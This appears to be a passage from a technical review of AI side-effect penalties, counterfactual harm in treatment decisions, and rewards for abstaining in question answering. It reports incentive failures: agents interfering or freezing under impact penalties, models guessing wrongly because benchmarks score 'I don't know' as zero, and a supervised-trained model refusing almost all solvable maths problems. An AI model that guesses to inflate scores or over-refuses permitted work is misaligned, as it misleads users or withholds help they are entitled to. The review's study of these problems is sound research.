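Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which. The agent would leave alone whatever follows from reaching its goal and could undo anything else. This works for the shopping trip, because the milk in the house is a result of the shopping and the open door is not. However, someone has to supply the graph, and they leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state. Another problem is that the agent would leave pollution from a running power station alone, because the pollution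 is a consequence of having built the station.

### Future tasks and the reference agent

Krakovna and colleagues made their recommendation while developing a new penalty. They derived the penalty from the idea that side effects matter because people will want other things done in the same place afterwards. If nobody were ever going to use the room again, breaking the vase in it would not matter.

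They therefore give the agent an extra reward for remaining able to carry out future tasks. Each future task i consists of reaching one particular state of the world. If the best route from the current state s takes Nᵢ(s) steps, the extra reward in a world without chance events is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \lambda\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{N_i(s)}$$

where F(i) is the probability of task i, which they set equal for all states. D(s) is 1 at the end of the episode and 1 − γ before it. The weight λ now multiplies a bonus for keeping options open, which plays the same part as a penalty for losing them.

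On its own, this bonus leads to interference. Suppose a world has two states, one where a dish of sushi is uneaten and one where a customer has eaten it. The agent can let the customer eat or hold the dish back. The uneaten state can become the eaten state in one step, but not the reverse. At γ = 0.9, with both future tasks equally likely, the bonus from the second step onwards is 0.45λ if the agent lets the customer eat and 0.855λ if it holds the dish back forever.

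Krakovna and colleagues use this kind of comparison to define interference formally. Let π′ be the baseline policy, the agent's default course of action, such as always choosing the no-op. Let W_π(s₀) be the expected discounted sum of the extra reward alone when the agent follows policy π from the initial state s₀. There is an interference incentive if some policy π satisfies

$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

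An agent with no task should have nothing to gain by departing from the baseline policy. The bonus fails this test in the sushi example, where the agent can gain by departing.

To remove the incentive, they add an imaginary reference agent, which has followed the baseline policy since the start of the episode and is now in state s′. The agent and the reference agent both set out for the same future goal, and whichever arrives first has to wait for the other. The value of the future task becomes

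$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}.$$

The reference agent did nothing, so in its world the customer has eaten the sushi and the agent can never reach the uneaten state. The future task of having uneaten sushi is therefore worth nothing, whatever the real agent does. Holding the dish back is now worth 0.405λ from the second step onwards, less than the 0.45λ for letting the customer eat. If the real agent breaks a vase, however, it still loses the value of every future task that needs the vase, because the reference agent has a whole one.

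The general proof is that waiting can only lengthen the trip to a future goal, so no policy can earn a larger bonus than the baseline policy. The proof covers only deterministic worlds, where the method also creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The new work therefore contributes a justification and a definition more than a different kind of behaviour.

Chance events complicate the comparison. Suppose a person walks in and knocks over the vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should let this happen when it would have happened anyway, and should leave the vase intact the rest of the time. The baseline must therefore be what would have happened on that particular occasion, because an average over both outcomes would be wrong in each case. A simulator can replay the same random numbers to reproduce those events, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside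 a simulator.

They tested the method in gridworlds with a sushi belt, with a vase on the shortest path to a goal, and with the box that can get stuck in a corner. In two more, the agent collects coins and can push boxes out of the way into places where it can't retrieve them. The table gives the average number of interferences (for sushi) or side effects (for the others) per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
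|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Neural-network estimate, no reference agent | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Neural-network estimate, with reference agent | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the starting state fails with the coins. They disappear once collected, so the agent cannot return to that state whatever happens to the boxes. With three boxes, the exact future-task method ran out of memory, and the neural network that replaced it still left about a third of the side effects.

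This experiment is more realistic than the earlier gridworld study. Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest λ that still let the agent do its task, which a designer could do without access to a hidden score. The agents also estimated the outcome of a no-op from their own experience, with results similar to those from an exact model. But none of the gridworlds contains a situation like the open door, where the agent must undo an earlier action to prevent delayed damage. The results support using the reference agent to prevent interference, while the case against the stepwise baseline rests on the reasoning about the door. That reasoning seems sound, but it doesn't show how often such situations arise.

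### When every action changes everything

Returning to the inaction baseline makes another problem worse, because the actual world and the baseline world have more time to diverge. In an environment as sensitive to small changes as the weather, even ordinary movements incur a heavy penalty, which gives the agent what Lindner and colleagues call an inaction incentive.

Suppose crossing a room adds 100 units of deviation, because it changes air currents and eventually the weather, and breaking a vase on the way adds one more. Breaking the vase earns a task reward of 1, and going around it earns 0.9. The agent prefers the detour only if λ is above 0.1, because it gives up 0.1 of reward to avoid one unit of deviation. But it prefers moving to standing still only if λ is below about 0.01. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the agent either stands still or breaks the vase.

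This problem is worse for a more capable agent, because it can foresee more of the consequences of each step. Making the agent worse at prediction wouldn't solve this, since it needs to predict harm to avoid it. A coarser description of the world helps somewhat. For instance, a system that forecasts demand for a shop can work with broad groups of customers instead of individuals. But changes in the weather show up in coarse descriptions too, and an advanced system might refine its own description to predict better. The inaction incentive does less damage when only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have such large effects, because the agent can do most of its work without them.

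Filan asked Krakovna about a butterfly whose wingbeat changes the weather a year later, and about someone who deliberately steers a hurricane into a city. The first presumably shouldn't count as a side effect, but the second should. Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities would penalise only the hurricane, because nobody can predict what the wingbeat will do. It would still penalise an agent that could predict how its own movements affect the weather. Lindner and colleagues considered this approach promising, though in 2021 they knew of no concrete method that used it.

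### Default, expected or safe

A disagreement about what a baseline should represent underlies these difficulties. Krakovna and colleagues think it should represent what happens by default. They accept that the default may be bad, but hold that an agent that does nothing has not caused the bad outcome, so the outcome isn't a side effect of its actions. The baseline is there only to filter out such outcomes so that the agent doesn't interfere with them. This approach needs the least human input, because nobody has to describe what ought to happen in each new environment. But someone must still define "doing nothing", and defining it as letting go of the wheel excuses the agent from too much harm.

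Rohin Shah has argued that the most natural baseline is what people expected the agent to do. His example also comes from driving. If the baseline is that other drivers do nothing from this moment on, they all fall unconscious, causing crashes and a huge traffic jam. Everyone who keeps driving normally then counts as having an enormous impact on everyone else. If the baseline is instead what people expected, normal driving has almost no impact and falling unconscious at the wheel has a large one.

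Krakovna replied that the plain inaction baseline would compare the other drivers with drivers who had never left their garages. Shah answered that the roads in that baseline world are always empty, so a person would constantly feel the impact of not being able to speed along them. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, since human lives aren't divided into episodes.

However, expectations require a lot of human input. They are subjective and hard to elicit, and Krakovna pointed out that a person may not have a definite expectation. Someone surprised by a friend's behaviour may also feel that they should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to turn his baseline into code. He was describing what people mean by impact and took no firm position on which baseline would best prevent catastrophes, so the two positions conflict less than they first seem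 to.

Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a policy that is known to be safe. For the car, this could be following the road, which Krakovna and colleagues had suggested. The coffee stays in its cup in that baseline, so the agent is penalized for spilling it. The formal test for interference also gives a sensible result here, because an agent with no task would keep the car on the road. However, experts have to design a safe policy for each kind of task. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can take a long time and isn't always feasible, and Krakovna and colleagues found it hard to define "following the road" without reference to a particular task.

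Designing a baseline policy is probably not worth the work for a cleaning robot that can safely stand still. For a moving car it seems unavoidable, because doing nothing leads to a crash and a passenger's expectations are too vague to program. In medicine, an established standard treatment can sometimes serve as the baseline.

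## Two treatments with the same recovery rate: harm against a default action

Recovery rates don't show how many patients a new treatment harms, even when doctors agree on what to compare it with. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors would still choose treatment 1, because the patients who die after receiving it would have died anyway.

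### Who would have lived untreated

Richens and colleagues count the patients that treatment 2 harms by using a structural causal model, in which three independent hidden factors determine what would happen to each patient under each option. Half of the patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust. A patient on treatment 2 dies if she is allergic, even if she is robust. The table gives the results for 100 patients.

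| Treatment | Live either way | Live only if treated | Die only if treated | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Ten of the 20 deaths after treatment 2 are patients who would have lived untreated. Richens and colleagues call this counterfactual harm, the amount by which a person is worse off than under a default action ā. The default action here is to give no treatment. If a patient receives treatment a and has outcome y, the harm is

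$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\}$$

where U is the patient's utility and y* is an outcome she might have had under the default action. The probability takes into account what her actual outcome reveals about her. Swapping the two utilities inside the brackets gives the benefit b.

Let U be 1 for survival and 0 for death. Someone who dies after treatment 2 was allergic, which doesn't change the probability that she was robust, so her harm is 0.5. Someone who dies after treatment 1 can't have been robust, so her harm is 0. Averaged over all patients, the expected harm is 0.1 for treatment 2 and 0 for treatment 1.

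The agent then maximises the harm-penalised utility,

$$V(a, y) = U(y) - \lambda\, h(a, y).$$

This resembles the penalties in the gridworlds, except that it measures how much worse off a person is instead of how much a room has changed. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1. If half as many patients were allergic, treatment 2 would save 90 per cent and harm 5 per cent, and it would score higher than treatment 1 for any λ below 2.

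A large λ can also make the agent avoid treating patients. Suppose treatment 2 is the only one available. Giving no treatment scores 0.5, and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, which is lower once λ exceeds 3. The agent then withholds treatment 2, even though it would raise survival from 50 to 80 per cent.

### Benefit minus harm

Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues explains why an ordinary utility maximiser can't tell the two treatments apart. The expected gain over the default action equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm:

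$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar a] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid a].$$

Every difference between the two outcomes is either a benefit or a harm, so subtracting total harm from total benefit gives the difference in utility. The gain is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2, and both equal 0.3. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore willing to harm one more patient whenever this saves one more.

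With the penalty, the expected score becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid a] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \bar a] + \mathbb{E}[b \mid a] - (1 + \lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[h \mid a].$$

The agent now accepts one unit of harm only for more than 1 + λ units of benefit. Treatment 2 produces four units of benefit per unit of harm, so the agent withholds it when λ exceeds 3. The default action affects the agent's choices only because harm has this extra weight.

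### Rewards that depend only on outcomes

A designer could try to get the same behaviour more simply by giving a lower reward for a death after treatment 2 than for a death after treatment 1. Richens and colleagues call such a reward a factual objective, because it depends only on the situation, the action and the actual outcome. Most rewards in machine learning are factual objectives, including those learned from human feedback.

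Their remaining theorems concern strictly harmful actions. An action is strictly harmful if another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

- Theorem 2 states that an agent maximising the harm-penalised utility, with any λ above 0, never takes a strictly harmful action. The less harmful alternative would always have a higher score.
- Theorem 3 states that for an agent maximising the user's expected utility, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make a strictly harmful action one of its best options.
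- Theorem 4 extends this to every factual objective, even if the agent trains again after the change.

Changing which patients are allergic illustrates the reasoning behind Theorem 4. If everyone allergic to treatment 2 would have died of the disease anyway, treatment 2 harms nobody. If they would all have lived, it harms 20 per cent of patients. Its survival rate is 80 per cent in both cases, so a factual objective gives it the same score. If the agent must choose between treatment 2 and a third treatment that also saves 80 per cent but harms 10 per cent in both cases, treatment 2 is less harmful in the first case and more harmful in the second. A factual objective gives the agent no reason to choose differently between the two cases.

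The theorems assume that the user's preferences depend on outcomes to some degree. Theorem 3 requires the best outcome of the default action to be better than the worst outcome of some other action, and vice versa. Theorem 4 requires such an overlap among the default action and two others. The setting is a single decision by one agent, with no hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome.

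Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with factual objectives are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain changes. The theorems prove that such changes exist, but not that they are likely. An agent that already maximises expected utility can make a strictly harmful choice only when two actions tie exactly, because the alternative must have at least as much utility. Theorem 2 also makes the strong assumption that the agent knows the true causal model.

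### Aversion to harm and aversion to risk

Penalising risk, a common way to make an agent cautious, is a factual objective. Richens and colleagues compare it with penalising harm in an example where Alice has invested $80. She expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default action is to leave the investment alone.

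An assistant that maximises the expected return chooses K = 20. This raises the average to $2,000, but if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant subtracts λ times the variance of the return. The clever trade then scores 110 − 10,000λ and cancelling scores 80, so the trade is better than cancelling only when λ is below 0.003. At those values, multiplying the investment scores higher than either, so the assistant never makes the trade, although Alice would gain $10 from it whatever the market did. Above about λ = 0.0031, the assistant cancels her investment. The variance includes market swings that would have happened anyway, and the assistant gives up Alice's expected profit to avoid them.

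A harm-averse assistant never cancels the investment. The trade causes no harm, so it scores 110 at every λ. Multiplying the investment by 20 harms Alice only if her return would have been negative. The probability of that is about 16 per cent, and the expected harm is about $158. The assistant multiplies the investment when λ is below about 11.9 and chooses the trade when λ is higher. Harm aversion therefore does not guarantee caution, since even at λ = 10 the assistant exposes Alice to large losses.

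### Choosing a dose

Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a dose-response model from Alessio Crippa and Nicola Orsini's 2016 meta-analysis of randomised trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose, in points on a standard psychiatric rating scale. The default action is a dose of zero, and a patient is harmed if her symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug.

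The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. At λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues consider a large λ appropriate because medical treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm. They also report that a dose with 2 per cent less effect than the maximum has 90 per cent less expected harm. Under the model's parameters, that dose is about 16.3 mg.

The 90 per cent is less impressive in absolute terms, because with the same parameters the expected harm at 19.3 mg is only about 0.005 points, against an average improvement of 10.4 points. This is why λ has to be so large to move the dose by 2 mg. The calculation also leaves out the drug's side effects, because utility here includes only symptom improvement.

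The harm estimate also depends on how much patients differ in their response to the drug. Richens and colleagues estimate this variation from the spread of the model's coefficients, but in a meta-analysis such a spread usually describes differences between trials rather than between patients. The example shows that the method is easy to apply to an existing model and can change a decision, but it is weak evidence that 17.3 mg is a better dose.

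### A second cause of the same damage

The definition builds on the counterfactual comparative account from philosophy, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The account has well-known counterexamples. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved concepts.

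One of Bradley's objections concerns pre-emption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the account implies that Alice didn't harm him, which seems wrong.

Richens and colleagues reply that the comparison should sometimes include only the direct effect of an action. Eve stole nothing because Alice took the clubs first. If we hold this fact fixed and remove Alice's theft, Bob still has his clubs, so Alice harmed him. Beckers and colleagues get the same answer from Joseph Halpern's definition of actual causation, which lets us hold some facts fixed when asking whether one event caused another.

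It is harder to know when to hold such facts fixed. In one case, a thief takes $1 from Bob and thereby stops a better thief from taking $2. In another, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but people tend to see harm only in the first. Richens and colleagues use the direct effect for the theft and the total effect for the shooting.

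Beckers and colleagues object that the theory gives no rule for choosing the default action, so a modeller can pick one that produces the result they want. Richens and colleagues answer that researchers who measure treatment effects have to make the same choice. The objection seems more serious for a reward function than for a philosophical example, because a designer has to choose the default before seeing the cases and can't consult intuition about each one.

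### Failing to help

Bradley also objects that the account treats a failure to help as harm. If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been with the gift, but few people would say that Batman harmed him.

Richens and colleagues judge harm against a default action. Batman has no duty to give away his clubs, so the default is to keep them, and keeping them causes no harm. If a shop assistant refused to hand over clubs that Robin had paid for, the default would be to hand them over, and the refusal would be harmful.

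The same applies to the two treatments. A passer-by who fails to treat a patient does no harm, because the default for a passer-by is no treatment. For a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1, the default is that treatment, so withholding it harms 30 patients in 100. The patients are the same in both cases. The formula can measure harm only after someone has decided what the agent owed the patient.

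### Default action or default utility

Beckers and colleagues handle such cases with a default utility instead, which is a level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect. In the United States, a waiter can expect a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms him. In much of Europe, the default utility is that of receiving no tip. Under their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

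- The outcome is worth less to the person than the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

The two definitions give different results for one of the examples used to illustrate them. A self-driving car detects a stationary car and will hit it within 8 seconds unless it changes course. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take control, so the car steers into a safety fence and Bob is injured. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car.

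If the default action is to do nothing, Bob receives a benefit of 0.5 and suffers no harm under the definition of Richens and colleagues. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at 1, since Bob could expect to arrive unhurt. They also hold fixed that his car never hit the other one, so without the turn into the fence he would have been unhurt. By their definition, the turn therefore harmed him. The harm isn't strict, because doing nothing would really have led to a worse crash. Bob claims he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the modeller includes an alert among the alternatives, the harm is strict.

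Beckers and colleagues criticise the default-action definition because under it the default action can never be harmful. Suppose a doctor gives the drug that the guidelines recommend, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that this zero only means the treatment did no harm compared with itself, and that to find out whether the drug did harm, one should compare it with no treatment.

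Richens and colleagues object that Beckers and colleagues find harm too easily, because any alternative with a better result will do. In Richens and colleagues' model, 16 patients in 100 would die after treatment 1 but live with treatment 2. If survival is the default utility and the alternatives include both treatments and no treatment, Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that treatment 1 harmed those patients. Richens and colleagues would say only that it was less effective for them. By the same count, treatment 2 also harms 16 in 100, so the two treatments no longer differ in harm. They differ again if the modeller makes giving no treatment the only alternative, which is much the same as choosing a default action.

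The definition of Beckers and colleagues requires searching through the alternatives and the facts that one might hold fixed, which is unworkable for a continuous range of options, such as doses. They expect models of harm to be small, and they have regulation in mind, where people judge an event after it happens. A default action seems better for a reward function, because the designer can fix it in advance and compute the penalty for every option.

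### What trials can and can't reveal

All the calculations so far assume that someone knows which patients would have lived untreated. A randomised trial can't show this, because each patient is either treated or untreated. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, work out what remains possible. If a fraction p of treated patients recover and a fraction q of untreated ones do, the share of patients harmed lies between

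$$\max(0,\; q - p) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(q,\; 1 - p).$$

In their example, 49 per cent recover with treatment and 21 per cent without it, so the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 21 per cent. For both treatments of Richens and colleagues, 80 per cent recover with treatment and 50 per cent without it, so the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 20 per cent. Even an infinitely large trial couldn't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. Theorem 4 rests on the fact that outcome statistics don't determine harm. That fact is also a problem for the remedy, because an agent with only those statistics can't compute the penalty.

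A common way to fill the gap is to assume that a patient who dies after treatment would have had the same chance of surviving untreated as anyone else. This gives the right answer for treatment 2, which is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, but it also gives 0.1 for treatment 1, which harms nobody.

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl proposed narrowing the range with data on people who chose their own treatment. Dawid and Senn work through one of their cases, in which the trial recovery rates are again 49 per cent with the drug and 21 per cent without it. Outside the trial, 70 per cent of men choose the drug. Men who choose it and recover make up 49 per cent of all men, which equals the trial's recovery rate with the drug, so no man who would decline the drug can recover on it. Men who decline it and recover make up 21 per cent of all men, which equals the trial's recovery rate without the drug, so no man who would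 choose the drug can recover without it. The drug therefore saves 49 men in 100 and harms 21. For women, the trial results are the same, but data from outside the trial imply that the drug harms none of them.

This use of the data is ingenious, but it requires people inside and outside the trial to be alike, which Dawid and Senn consider implausible. They cite an arthritis study whose two parts followed nearly identical protocols, but patients taking the same drug had different outcomes in the two parts.

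Dawid and Senn also doubt that knowing the harm helps anyone choose a treatment. If a harm counts three times as much as a benefit (λ = 2), the drug's weighted harm to men is 63 and its benefit is 49, so a doctor following this rule withholds it from all of them. As a result, 21 per cent of men recover instead of 49 per cent. They find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

A doctor could do better than either by asking each man which treatment he wants and giving it to him. Then 70 per cent would recover, as they did outside the trial. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) prove more generally that the additional data raise the lower limit on harm exactly when they would also improve the expected results of a doctor who knows what each patient would choose. The doctor can use these data without a penalty for harm.

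### More deaths for less harm

Sarvet and Stensrud compare counterfactual harm with what they call interventionist harm, which occurs when a patient gets a treatment whose expected result, given what is known about her, is worse than that of no treatment. Trials can measure interventionist harm. By this definition, neither treatment 1 nor treatment 2 is harmful, since both raise the chance of survival from 50 to 80 per cent. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that a policy that puts extra weight on avoiding counterfactual harm will generally let more people die. They add that nobody could check whether such a policy had worked, because patients never learn what would have happened to them otherwise.

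The first point applies when λ is large enough to make the agent give up recoveries, as when it withholds treatment 2 and 30 more patients in 100 die. It doesn't apply to the original choice between the two treatments, where the agent can avoid harm without any extra deaths. Someone who thinks it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient than for the disease to do so may accept some extra deaths, but few people would accept 30 in 100.

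Mueller and Pearl strongly objected to the idea that a rational decision-maker could ignore counterfactuals altogether. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, responded by proving that the two approaches always agree about harm in what they call uncontroversial settings, where people who accept counterfactuals and people who reject them would make equivalent decisions. The disagreement remains for cases in which avoiding harm means more deaths.

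*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends preferences about what would have happened. It derives them from axioms, which shows that a person can hold them without contradicting herself, and argues that statisticians shouldn't tell decision-makers what to value. This is a good answer to the charge that such preferences are irrational, but it doesn't help an agent find out how much harm a treatment does.

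Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without a reliable causal model could assume the highest harm compatible with the data, so that it never accepts more harm per unit of benefit than its designer allowed. That upper limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so each scores 0.8 − 0.2λ, against 0.5 for no treatment. If λ exceeds 1.5, the agent withholds both treatments, including treatment 1, which harms nobody.

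## Scoring "I don't know" as zero in question answering

Harm is easier to measure in question answering than in medicine, because anyone with an answer key can see which answers were wrong. A language model that receives a factual question can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain by saying "I don't know". The reward for abstaining serves as the baseline, and designers usually set it at zero. Whether the model learns to guess, to abstain when unsure or to abstain every time depends largely on how the other two rewards compare with that zero. (Refusing a harmful request is a separate problem, because the model may well have the answer.)

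Most tests of language models award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday, so guessing earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

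They also checked ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains false statements. If two models have learned the same facts and only one guesses when unsure, the one that guesses has the higher expected score on all nine. Developers who compare models by these scores therefore have a reason to prefer it.

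Models start making errors before this scoring affects them. They first learn to imitate a large body of text, and facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to learn that way. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to abstain on those questions, but not if abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer.

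### The threshold for answering

Let c be the reward for a correct answer, a the reward for abstaining and w the reward for a wrong answer, and let q be the probability that the model's answer would be correct. Answering earns qc + (1 − q)w on average. This is more than a when

$$q > \frac{a - w}{c - w}.$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. It measures how far up the reward for abstaining sits on the scale from the reward for a wrong answer to the reward for a correct one.

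| Correct (c) | Abstain (a) | Wrong (w) | Answer when confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |

A designer who wants a threshold of 75 per cent can either triple the penalty for a wrong answer or raise the reward for abstaining to 0.5. In both cases, the score for abstaining is three quarters of the way from the score for a wrong answer to the score for a correct one.

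The sign of the reward for a wrong answer doesn't determine the threshold. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers give the same threshold as 1, 0 and −1. With 1, −1 and −1, the model should always guess, because abstaining is penalized as much as answering wrongly. Each question is a single decision, so adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change when the model should answer, just as it makes no difference in episodes of equal length.

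If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). The penalty weight λ is then the cost of one wrong answer, counted in correct answers. A designer who starts from a desired threshold t can solve for the penalty, which is

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Kalai and colleagues propose stating this rule in the instructions of existing tests. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (For 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

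The case for stating the threshold is that a single model can then score best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a model that says "I don't know" more often scores better when the penalty is large, but worse when it is small. Kalai and colleagues concede that the penalty would ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm varies with the application and the user. They also acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how bad an error is.

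Stating the penalty did little to make models abstain if they had not been trained with it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave eleven leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, announced penalties of up to 100 points per mistake and allowed them to abstain. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1 per cent of questions and got more than 10 per cent wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 10 per cent wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains averages 0. Newer systems may respond better than those tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2.

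### Moving the reward for abstention

Most researchers who train with these rewards use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The noise-reducing baseline in these methods is the mean reward of a group of responses to the same question, so training makes responses that score above the mean more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose a group of eight contains four correct answers, three wrong ones and one abstention. With λ = 1, the mean is (4 − 3)/8 = 0.125. The abstention scores 0, which is below the mean, so abstaining becomes less likely. With λ = 3, the mean is (4 − 9)/8 = −0.625, so abstaining becomes more likely. The model was right in four of its seven attempts, or 57 per cent, which is above the 50 per cent threshold for λ = 1 and below the 75 per cent threshold for λ = 3. The group therefore provides an estimate of q without the model having to state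 its confidence.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model. They trained it on factual questions accompanied by retrieved documents, and a larger language model judged the answers. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and they varied the reward for abstaining. The table gives percentages of test questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answered |
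|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 53 |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 60 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 68 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 76 |

Every increase in the reward for abstaining led to more abstentions and fewer errors, as the formula predicts. Raising the reward from −1 to 0 removed about 20 errors per 100 questions, but also about 4 correct answers. Raising it further to 0.5 removed fewer than 4 additional errors and about 6 additional correct answers.

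Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. However, they judge the models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the training reward with abstention at 0, so a model trained on that reward should do well. If the test gave half a point for abstaining, the model trained with an abstention reward of 0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2. The experiment shows that the reward controls how often the model abstains, but it can't measure what an abstention is worth to a user.

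On questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with abstention scored at 0 abstained 84.5 per cent of the time, while the one trained with it scored at −1 was wrong on nearly all of them. The first model did not become too cautious on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the training data, where it abstained on 2.7 per cent of problems and solved 84.6 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent before training.

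Wei and colleagues also tried R-Tuning, a supervised method. They labelled a training question "I don't know" if the model had failed it in all 256 attempts, then trained the model to copy the labels. On GSM8K, the trained model abstained on 91.3 per cent of problems and solved 2.4 per cent. The training seems to have taught it to abstain on unfamiliar material in general, including problems it could have solved.

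### Raising the penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues kept the score for abstaining at 0 and varied λ, training a separate model for each value. In their first experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15 per cent of the puzzles wrong. With λ between 1 and 5, errors fell to 3 per cent or less. These models abstained on 5 to 15 per cent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 per cent of the hard ones.

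The second experiment used Qwen3.5-4B and the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. With λ = 0, the model solved 88.6 per cent of the problems and got 11.4 per cent wrong. At λ = 1, errors fell to 6.25 per cent, and the share of correct answers dropped by only a percentage point. At λ = 10, errors fell to 2.75 per cent, but the model abstained on 34 per cent of the problems and solved only about 63 per cent. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 10 therefore lost about seven correct answers for each error avoided, which is worthwhile only for someone who values avoiding an error more than getting seven correct answers.

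Many abstentions came from an unlucky line of reasoning on a puzzle that the model could solve. The logic-puzzle model trained at λ = 1 solved 77.5 per cent of puzzles and abstained on 19.5 per cent. When Mohamadi and colleagues had it retry a puzzle after each abstention, up to 64 attempts in all, it solved 92.5 per cent and abstained on 0.5 per cent, while errors rose from 3 to 7 per cent. It answered 19 more puzzles per 100 and got 15 of them right.

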